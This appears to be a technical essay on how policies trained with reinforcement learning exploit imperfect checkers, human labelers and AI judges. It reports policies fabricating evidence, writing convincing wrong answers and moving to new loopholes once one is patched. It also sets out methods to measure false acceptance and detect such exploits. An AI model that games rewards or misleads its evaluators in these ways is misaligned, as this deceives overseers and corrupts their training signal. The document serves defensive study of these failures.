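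Stricter tests can catch more wrong solutions but also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generates plausible but wrong solutions to SWE-bench problems and adds tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing solutions, or about 20%. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the researchers first had to fix or remove tests on 53 of 500 tasks because these were tied to how the official solution worked. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in its benchmark, which is built from competitive programming problems. It identifies nine of 154 problems as ambiguous, including some where several outputs are valid but the checker accepts only one.

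Maths checkers mostly fail on formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them by rule in ways that kept the meaning, such as adding a full stop, or changed it, such as adding one to a number. Because the rule determines the right verdict, nobody had to label anything. Four common checkers gave these results:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict | Off-by-one answers accepted when the reference is 10,000 or more |
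|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Text, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | 0% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default math-verify setting's failures. If a refresh led a policy to end its answers with a full stop, its measured accuracy could fall even though its maths had not changed. The off-by-one errors come from a tolerance of 0.01%, which is sensible for rounding but means the checker always accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, a difference of exactly 0.01%.

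Real policies don't produce these variants at equal rates, so Xin's percentages don't estimate the error on actual outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports errors on 500 answers by a maths model. A rule-based checker wrongly failed 52 and wrongly passed none, while an AI judge wrongly failed 81 and wrongly passed 168. The rule-based checker rejected 0.028672, for example, because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625.

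These figures suggest that rule-based checkers provide better evidence about an exploit, because their errors seldom reward a wrong answer. But these checkers suit only simple answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the choice between a rule-based checker and an AI judge made little difference when training on mostly numeric answers, but a large difference when the answers were complex mathematical expressions.

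### Checking the checker

Some tests of a checker are very easy to run. The official solution should pass and an empty one should fail, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for every task in their revised benchmark. Xin's rewrites do the same for maths. Developers should record checker crashes and timeouts separately, because a crash on a wrong answer can otherwise look like a correct rejection.

The checker's error rates also need measuring on each policy's own answers. Someone qualified can review 100 random passes and 100 random failures from each policy without knowing which policy wrote them. If 50% of a policy's answers pass, and the reviewer finds that 90% of the sampled passes and 10% of the sampled failures are correct, the policy's estimated true accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If the same calculation shifts the other policy's result much further from its measured pass rate,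 the checker's errors affect the two policies differently, and the comparison should use the corrected figures. Samples this small leave wide margins of error, as they would in an expert audit.

When the flaw is that the agent can see or change something it shouldn't, blocking that access can work well. In Thaman's experiments, such restrictions cut exploit use by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the task success rate.

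### From code and maths to advice and essays

The exploit may not occur on verifiable tasks. A policy that fabricates studies in research answers, for example, is unlikely to cite any when it solves an equation. Developers should therefore measure the exploit rate on the verifiable tasks first. If it is near zero, good results on those tasks don't show whether the refresh removed the exploit from research answers.

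Even when a similar exploit does occur, the result may not carry over. A labeler who can run a program can catch a false claim about its output, but a labeler who reads an essay may have to take its sources on trust. The same refresh could therefore correct the reward model on code and entrench fabrication in essays. A reward model can also improve in one domain and get worse in another, as GRM-Llama-3.2 did on law and maths after Liu and colleagues edited it.

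The experiments on cheating in code offer some support for transfer, since Yudelson and Ivanov saw cheating spread to unfamiliar coding tasks. But these experiments examined what policies do, not which answers a reward model prefers, and only on coding tasks. Even within code, the djinn experiments found a large difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS. Most of the evidence about checker errors comes from maths, and of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

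The criteria for grading open-ended tasks may also be wrong, a problem that verifiable tasks mostly avoid. Gupta and Joshi describe medical training runs in which AI judges scored answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. That share did not grow with a strong judge, but judges who compared the answers without the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the list accurately, but the list missed much of what made an answer good.

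Developers can make verifiable tasks more like the open-ended ones. To test for fabricated evidence, they could use research questions whose answers are figures in a public database. These tasks still let the policy use the same exploit. One program checks the figure, and another checks that each cited paper exists under the stated title and authors. Neither program checks whether a real paper supports the claim, so this tests only for invented sources.

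### Kimi K2's critic

The developers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, relied on training on verifiable tasks carrying over to subjective ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that the model acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria, some of them intended to prevent reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, the developers continuously refreshed this critic with trusted labels from the policy's latest outputs on verifiable tasks. The report claims that this improves the critic's judgement on complex tasks without a verifiable answer, and Kimi's announcement gives writing a research report as a typical task of that kind.

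The idea is plausible, because the critic keeps learning from current outputs and from verdicts that people's preferences can't bias. But the published results measure the final policy, not the critic. K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. It also won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, while the next-best model in the report won 72.8%. Neither test included a version of K2 whose critic received no verified updates, so the larger model, the new data or the written criteria could explain the results.

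High scores of this kind don't rule out an exploit either. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that won 89.6% on the same creative writing test after learning to write answers that fooled even the stronger judge meant to measure its quality. Nothing suggests that K2 did this.

A developer could test whether verified labels help in other domains by holding one domain out. One copy of the reward model trains with verified labels for code and maths, and another trains without them. Both then score responses to research questions with known answers. The checker for these questions must have played no part in training. If the first copy ranks correct responses above incorrect ones more often than the second, the verified labels have helped beyond code and maths. Essays with no known answer are quite different from these questions, so open-ended tasks still need exploit pairs and expert audits.

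### Costs of building and maintaining checkers

Running a checker takes little computing time. Xin's audit produced 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors, with a limit of five seconds per verdict, so it took at most about 430 hours of computing. Experts could need more than 500 hours to audit 600 outputs.

Sound tasks take much more work to produce. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, or about 5,100 reviews in total. The later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on an existing benchmark, or about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. They and the project team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. For each repair the engineers made, a second engineer who had not seen the original task solved it from the new text alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed.

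Some flaws are cheap to fix once someone has found them. Gupta and Joshi report an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Developers can also reuse a sound set of tasks at every refresh, whereas experts have to judge each policy's new outputs afresh. But the set won't stay sound by itself. Dan and colleagues found that stronger agents run into flaws that earlier ones never reached, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores 18 months after releasing it. Developers therefore have to repeat the manual review of passes and failures at each refresh, even when the tasks and their checkers haven't changed.

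## Measuring how often evaluators accept wrong answers

Developers can use trusted labels to test evaluators as well as policies and reward models. They collect answers that a trusted source has marked right or wrong, show them to evaluators without the marks, and measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the evaluators accept. If the evaluators who will label data for the next refresh accept more wrong answers from the current policy than from an earlier one, their labels will be worse, and developers can find this out before paying for them.

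### How false acceptances become reward

Let f be the false acceptance rate and s the share of right answers that evaluators accept. The difference,

J = s − f,

is Youden's J, a standard summary of how good a diagnostic test is. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one who accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

J also gives a rough prediction of what a refresh will do. Suppose a labeler compares a right answer with a wrong one by judging each separately. She picks the one she accepts, and tosses a coin if she accepts both or neither. The probability that she picks the wrong answer is

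f(1 − s) + ½[fs + (1 − f)(1 − s)] = (1 − J)/2.

If evaluators accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6 and the wrong answer wins 20% of comparisons. By the log-odds formula from earlier, the refreshed reward model will score wrong answers 1.39 lower than right ones. If false acceptance rises to 50%, J falls to 0.4, the wrong answer wins 30% of comparisons, and the score difference shrinks to 0.85. Wrong answers win most comparisons only when evaluators accept them more often than right ones, which makes J negative. A rise in false acceptance is therefore a warning of entrenchment, and a negative J almost directly predicts it. The formula is only a guide, because real labelers compare two answers side by side instead of judging each separately.

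An overall J can hide the exploit. Suppose evaluators accept 30% of ordinary wrong answers but 92% of those that cite invented studies, and a third of all wrong answers cite them. The overall false acceptance rate is then 51% and J is 0.39, which looks tolerable even though evaluators accept wrong answers with invented studies slightly more often than right answers. Developers should calculate f separately for wrong answers that use the exploit.

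In theory, false rejections do less harm than false acceptances. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n sampling with a judge that only accepts or rejects. With enough samples, the judge nearly always accepts something, so the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. If half the policy's answers are right, that share is 75% when f is 30% and 64% when f is 50%, and drawing more samples doesn't raise it. A judge that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half the right ones sets no such ceiling and only slows the search.

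*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), by contrast, found that the errors a trained policy generalises from an AI judge are systematic false rejections. When judges shared a doubt about some kind of answer, the policy learned to refuse, and using a jury of several judges didn't remove the problem. This is a reason to report s and f separately as well as their difference.

### Natural errors and planted errors

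The most direct way to measure false acceptance is to use wrong answers that the policy wrote. Experts or a checking program supply trusted verdicts on which answers are wrong. Evaluators then judge the same answers with the labelers' usual time limit, tools and instructions.

Two policies can have different false acceptance rates just because they get different questions wrong. Suppose half of the old policy's wrong answers are on easy questions, where evaluators accept 20% of them, and half are on hard questions, where they accept 50%. Its false acceptance rate is 35%. If the new policy learns to answer the easy questions correctly, its remaining errors are all on hard ones and the rate rises to 50%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. Restricting the comparison to questions that both policies got wrong avoids this problem but discards data. If each policy gets half the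 questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, only a quarter of the questions remain.

The trusted source also has to be able to recognise natural errors. If an invented study fools the expert too, the answer citing it enters the data as a right answer that evaluators correctly accepted.

Alternatively, developers can have someone insert a known mistake into a sound answer, then record whether evaluators catch it. In OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, people inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, so the researchers knew what a reviewer ought to find. Planting errors takes less work per wrong answer, because nobody has to search the policy's output for mistakes, and developers can reuse the same set at every refresh.

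But planted errors have the same weakness as the edited flaws in exploit pairs: they don't come from a policy trained to get past evaluators. They can be much easier to catch than errors that do, at least for automated detectors. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%). On wrong programs from a policy that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF, it did little better than guessing. Flaws that a model was trained to write aren't quite the same as bugs that a person plants, and the probe isn't a human evaluator. Still, I would not take a good result on planted errors as evidence that labelers can catch the current policy's errors.

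A fixed set of planted errors makes a good control. Suppose false acceptance rises from 30% to 50% on the policies' natural errors but stays at 30% on the planted ones. The likely explanation is that the policies' errors have become harder to catch, not that the evaluators have become careless. If both rates rise, the developer should first check for fatigue, new instructions or changes in the labeling pool.

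### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

The founding study of this effect, by Wen and colleagues, is also the source of the running example. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the question-answering task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without time limits, had already determined the right answers. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a solution counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

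The policies had 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. They had found in a pilot that evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and this reward predicted evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

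The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question with access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups had passed a training round that removed careless evaluators, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They didn't know which policy had written an answer and never saw the same question twice.

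The sample had 250 questions per dataset. The old and new policies were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, with the two cases balanced, and only one policy was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the responses to estimate overall rates, but calculated false acceptance only on questions that both policies got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
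|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The sample included only about 100 shared wrong answers per dataset. If each answer had one evaluator, the margin of error on each rise in false acceptance would be about 13 percentage points either way, which leaves the size of this clear effect uncertain.

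The error rates in the third column count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. When half the answers are right, the error rate equals (1 − J)/2, which is also the rough probability that a labeller prefers a wrong answer to a right one. For the policy trained against the task-specific reward model, that would be 58.5%, so if these evaluators had labelled its answers for a refresh, their labels might well have favoured wrong answers overall. In the other two cases, the labels would have favoured right answers, but only narrowly. This is my extrapolation, since nobody refreshed a reward model in the study. The calculation also counts "not sure" as a rejection, which lowers the acceptance of right answers.

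Evaluator carelessness or bad luck with recruitment is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators used the full three minutes on both policies' answers to questions. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with greater variety. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering settings and for 90% in programming.

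In the most informative check, the researchers used the same algorithm but rewarded true correctness. The policies became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. On questions, these policies' arguments often left evaluators unsure. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems responsible for most of the effect.

Evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. When answering questions, both policies fabricated evidence, but the original policy's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's fitted the argument. The original policy also contradicted itself more. In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote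 but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

The programming result is less surprising, because its reward came from simple tests like those the evaluators wrote. The question-answering result is harder to dismiss, because the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators with no time limit, and the general one was trained on votes on unrelated conversations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two domains, asked only for binary verdicts, and didn't vary the evaluators' skill. More time might have helped the evaluators considerably, as it did the experts who rechecked their verdicts in the *DeepFact* study.

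### AI judges that a policy trains against

Follow-up work has mostly measured AI judges, which cost far less to test than people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closest to the original result. It reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language all became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. It is not a replication, because it measures satisfaction rather than false acceptance.

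*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures false acceptance itself. A policy trained through self-play against an AI judge that had no reference answers. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, while the policy's true accuracy stayed essentially the same. The paper expresses the difference between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy q as

pass rate − q = (1 − q)f − q(1 − s).

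In the worked example from the start of this section, where q is 50%, the difference grows from 10 points to 20 as f rises from 30% to 50%. The difference can never exceed 1 − q, so a policy that is right 95% of the time can look at most 5 points better than it is, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

A judge told to solve the problem itself and then compare answers still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. If it had solved the problem independently, the paper argues, its false acceptance rate could not have exceeded its own error rate, which was 7%. The candidate answer must therefore have influenced what the judge presented as its own solution. A developer who uses this kind of judge should make it commit to an answer before it sees the policy's answer.

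Adding more AI judges has the same drawback as adding AI verifiers to an expert audit. If two judges each accept half of the wrong answers, both will accept a quarter of them if their errors are independent, and more if they tend to make the same errors. The AI reviewers tested by Kim and colleagues had 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, including losing track of material across long papers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also cites self-play experiments by Zhou in which the errors that fooled one judge also fooled judges from other model families, so switching to a different AI judge may not be a reliable way to check a refresh.

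*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* kept the judges fixed and counted false acceptances as the policy trained. Within a model family, exploitation tended to grow faster with weaker judges. True performance did not improve. The wrong answers were fluent, confident solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error, so they resemble fabricated evidence much more closely than the meaningless strings that fooled the judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

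A single right-or-wrong verdict is often too crude for open-ended tasks, so developers score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science prompts with two judges. On responses from an untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The study tracks an "exploitation rate". Of the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the start, this is the weighted share that the panel considers unmet. In the medical training runs from Gupta and Joshi's review, a measure of this kind grew only under the weak judge.

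The exploitation rate has a different denominator from the false acceptance rate, though the two are easy to confuse. If an answer set fails to meet 100 criteria and the judge wrongly credits 5 of them, the false acceptance rate is 5%. If the policy has also actually met only 5 new criteria since training began, the exploitation rate is 50%. The exploitation rate can therefore rise just because real improvement has stopped. Developers need the false acceptance rate to predict the quality of the next refresh's labels, but the exploitation rate is better for deciding whether a recent rise in reward is real.

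None of these measures can come from the training records alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which correct answers can't be distinguished from exploits using the information available during training. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so someone has to check which answers are correct using information from outside training.

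### Correcting an approval rate

Once developers know f and s, they can estimate how many of a policy's answers are really right from the share that evaluators approve. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

share correct = (approval rate − f) / (s − f).

The denominator is Youden's J. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the correction for AI judges and give confidence intervals for it. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each model, they used a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time.

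The formula is risky to use for a refresh because it assumes that evaluators' error rates depend on whether an answer is right but not on which policy wrote it. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF changes those rates. The table applies the correction to a new policy that is no more accurate than the old one but gives more convincing wrong answers.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
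| Right answers accepted (s) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 30% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected with the old policy's error rates | 50% | 67% |
| Corrected with each policy's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

Without correction, the new policy appears to have improved by 10 points. The stale correction raises this to 17 points, which is worse than not correcting at all. It also looks more rigorous, so the mistake is harder to spot.

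The size of the mistake follows from the formula. If s changes by Δs and f by Δf between policies, and a developer keeps using the old values, the estimate is off by

[q·Δs + (1 − q)·Δf] / J_old,

where q is the new policy's true accuracy. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 17 points. Division by J amplifies the error, so poor evaluators make a stale correction more dangerous. And if RLHF only makes wrong answers more convincing, the error always flatters the new policy.

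### Sharing one calibration set between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this mistake can affect real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two AI judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A third of the questions formed a calibration set for measuring the judges' error rates. In the shared version, Fiedler estimated these rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a developer might do with an established policy and a new one.

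On biology questions, Gemma was truly more accurate, by 4.8 points. The judges' estimates were far off:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen on biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw approval | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, error rates shared | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (interval −63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
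| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with intervals that excluded zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true figure was 76.6%.

The main cause was how often Mistral Large accepted right answers: 75% of the time for Gemma, compared with 99% for Qwen. Its false acceptance rates differed much less, at 65% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen. After a refresh, a developer who re-measures only false acceptance and reuses the old figure for right answers could therefore get the direction of the change wrong. A corrected policy that adds caveats or stops citing studies might lose approval for good answers, and correcting with the old figure would then make it look worse than it is.

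Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them. On biology these gave a clear warning, with Mistral Large's J at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On maths they looked fairly good, and the intervals for the difference included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, when the models were practically tied. So when the expected difference between policies is small, a reassuring comparison of J values is not enough to justify reusing old error rates.

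### Combining trusted labels with approval rates

The last row of the biology table uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. Instead of inverting the evaluators' error rates, it starts from the trusted labels and uses the approval rate to adjust for a lucky or unlucky sample:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (approval rate on all outputs − approval rate on the labelled sample).

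Suppose experts check 200 of the new policy's outputs and find 52% correct. Evaluators approved 73% of those 200 but 70% of the policy's outputs overall, so the sample was probably a little better than average. Subtracting λ times this 3-point difference from 52% adjusts for that. For a large pool of unlabelled outputs, the best λ is about q(1 − q)J / [p(1 − p)], where p is the approval rate. The new policy's figures give a λ of 0.48, so the adjusted estimate is 52% − 0.48 × 3%, or about 50.6%.

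As J approaches zero, so does λ, and PPI++ relies on the trusted labels alone, so it doesn't become unstable as the older correction does. For the same reason, it gains little from bad evaluators. In the worked example, the evaluators' verdicts make 200 trusted labels as informative as 320 for the old policy but only about 247 for the new one, because the new policy fools the evaluators more.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference, unlike Rogan–Gladen, becomes biased when the labelled sample and the full set contain different proportions of right answers. Both are right, so the choice depends on how developers collect the labels. If experts judge a random sample of the policy's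 own outputs, PPI++ is the better estimator. If developers deliberately include extra wrong answers in the labelled set, perhaps to measure false acceptance precisely, they should use Rogan–Gladen or reweight the sample to match the full set.

PPI++ doesn't make an old calibration set usable either. Fiedler shows that adapting it to work with another model's labels reduces it to the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same division by J. Even with separate calibration, PPI++ estimated a lead of about 14 points on biology when the true lead was under 5.

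For a developer with 200 trusted labels, counting correct answers directly usually gives a more precise estimate of the new policy's accuracy than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Labeling 200 random outputs gives the accuracy to within 7 points. Using the labels on 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate s and f, then correcting a very large number of evaluator verdicts, gives it only to within 14. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, when evaluators err equally often in both directions, the correction can beat direct counting only if J exceeds about 0.71. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. So when checking a refresh, the labels are mainly useful for measuring false acceptance itself.

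### When evaluators find almost nothing wrong

A very low defect count after a refresh may only mean that the evaluators miss nearly all defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with human review of a food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items that appeared in the cart without being ordered.

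The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct for missed defects when a check flags nothing. With no flags to scale up, it estimates a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. A check that does flag something can still greatly undercount defects. If it catches a fifth of defects and never flags a sound conversation, a reported rate of 10% means that half the conversations are defective.

The zero, however, arose because the check that decided whether a conversation passed was not connected to the AI judge's quality scores and could fail only on crashes or fixed rules. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of the corpus's 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the cart or in order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". These results come from one company testing its own product, and the percentages are less reliable than the general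 lesson that a check can pass conversations in which the judge has noted problems. The results also suggest an easy first step when evaluators report no fabricated evidence: reading their free-text comments to see whether the form gave them anywhere to record it.

As with an expert audit that finds no fabrications, a useful bound on the fabrication rate depends on how often evaluators catch the retrained policy's own fabrications. If they catch only 20%, finding none in 300 answers is consistent with a rate of up to 5%.

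### How many fresh labels it takes

To detect a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 50% with 80% probability, developers need about 90 wrong answers from each policy. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370. Experts have to judge right answers as well to find the wrong ones, so collecting 90 wrong answers requires about 180 verdicts per policy if half the answers are wrong, and 900 if only 10% are. At 25 minutes per verdict, the rate for checking claims in *DeepFact*, that is 75 or 375 hours per policy. Restricting the comparison to questions that both policies got wrong would take longer.

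Every policy in the comparison needs its own labels, which are the main expense because each refresh produces a new policy. The trusted labels for the old policy's answers remain valid because those answers don't change. However, a current group of evaluators should judge the old answers again, mixed with the new ones, because people leave and developers revise the instructions.

The expert audit described earlier can supply most of this, because its 300 outputs per policy already have trusted verdicts on correctness. Having ordinary labelers judge the same outputs for three to ten minutes each, as in Wen and colleagues' human study, adds 15 to 50 hours per policy. That whole study took 150 hours.

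## Training against the refreshed reward model to see what the policy exploits next

A refreshed reward model can score every known exploit correctly and still fail once a policy trains against it, because training can produce answers that weren't in the test. Developers can check for this by repeating the training with the refreshed model and examining what the policy learns. This takes far more compute than the other checks, but it is the only one that uses policy training to search for new exploits.

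Static tests don't even reliably show which known exploit a policy will use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems against seven AI judges. They first measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The policy almost never wrote such answers naturally, so in most runs they started from a version fine-tuned on data that included some. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first exploit was the one that the judge accepted most often in only six of them. In all 12, it was the one with the highest exposure:

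exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Each training step used 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 25% of the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers earns only about 0.7, even if it fools the judge 90% of the time. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold.

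Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had previously exploited first. The policy moved to a different pattern, with a delay of just 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. A test on the blocked pattern would have given a perfect result in both runs.

### Starting with and without the exploit

The retraining test uses two starting checkpoints, one from before the exploit spread and one that already uses it. Developers train policies from each checkpoint against the old and refreshed reward models, with several seeds per combination, and compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the original model. They plot the reward, the rate of each known exploit, and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the labelers, such as expert verdicts at a few checkpoints, for every run.

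If reward rises while quality falls, the policy is probably exploiting something. If a known exploit becomes more common at the same time, it is the most likely cause. If the rates of all known exploits stay flat, the policy has probably found a new one.

The two starting points help to separate a reward model that still favours the exploit from a policy that has merely kept a habit:

| Policy that starts without the exploit | Policy that starts with it | Likely explanation |
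|---|---|---|
| Rate stays low | Rate falls | The exploit no longer earns extra reward |
| Rate rises | Rate stays high | The exploit still earns extra reward |
| Rate stays low | Rate stays high | The second policy has kept a habit, or the first has not yet found an exploit that still works |
| Rate rises | Rate falls | The exploit works on only some prompts, or the second policy has found something that earns more |

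In the third case, developers can sort the second policy's answers into sound and fabricated ones and compare their scores under the refreshed model. If the sound answers score higher, the policy has kept a habit of fabricating that longer training should weaken. If the fabricated answers score higher, the exploit still works and the other policy hasn't found it.

Both starting points can mislead when the exploit rate is extreme, because the toy policy described earlier changes very slowly when it fabricates almost never or almost always. For a given positive gap, the fabrication rate takes about 76 times as long to rise to 50% from 0.1% as from 10%. For a given negative gap, it takes about 69 times as long to fall to 10% from 99.9% as from 60%. A checkpoint that fabricates in about half its answers is therefore a better choice than one that almost always does.

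For the other starting point, developers can add a third set of runs from a clean checkpoint fine-tuned on a small share of fabricated answers. When Lyu and colleagues seeded a pattern in 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, it never took hold in their 24 core runs. At 4%, it took hold in 7 of 112 combinations of run and pattern. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that an unseeded run can stay free of the exploit just because the policy seldom tries it.

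The prompts should include hard problems, because Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on those. When few honest answers succeed, an accepted exploit stands out from its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems. Runs should also continue after the first exploit appears. In several of their runs, a second pattern overtook the first, which measurements of the starting policy had not predicted.

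### Picking the best of n answers

Applying best-of-n sampling to the starting policy's answers takes less compute because it doesn't require training a policy. If fabrication is more common among the answers that the refreshed reward model scores highest than among all the answers, the model tends to score fabrication higher. The old and refreshed reward models can score the same answers, and one set of 64 also gives results for every smaller n.

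The usual formula for how far this selection moves the policy is

KL divergence ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 3.2 nats for n = 64. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the policy's possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, ln n + (n − 1) × average(ln u), and the average of ln u is −1/n.

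*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The paper also shows that when no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, the error is below 0.1 nats if every answer has a probability below about 1 in 80,000, which should hold for nearly all long research answers.

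Best-of-n selection can only find exploits that the starting policy already produces. If the policy fabricates in 10% of its answers, 99.9% of groups of 64 contain a fabrication, so the test works well. If an unfamiliar exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, only 6% of groups contain it, so it can appear in at most 6% of the chosen answers, even if it always scores highest. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step changed.

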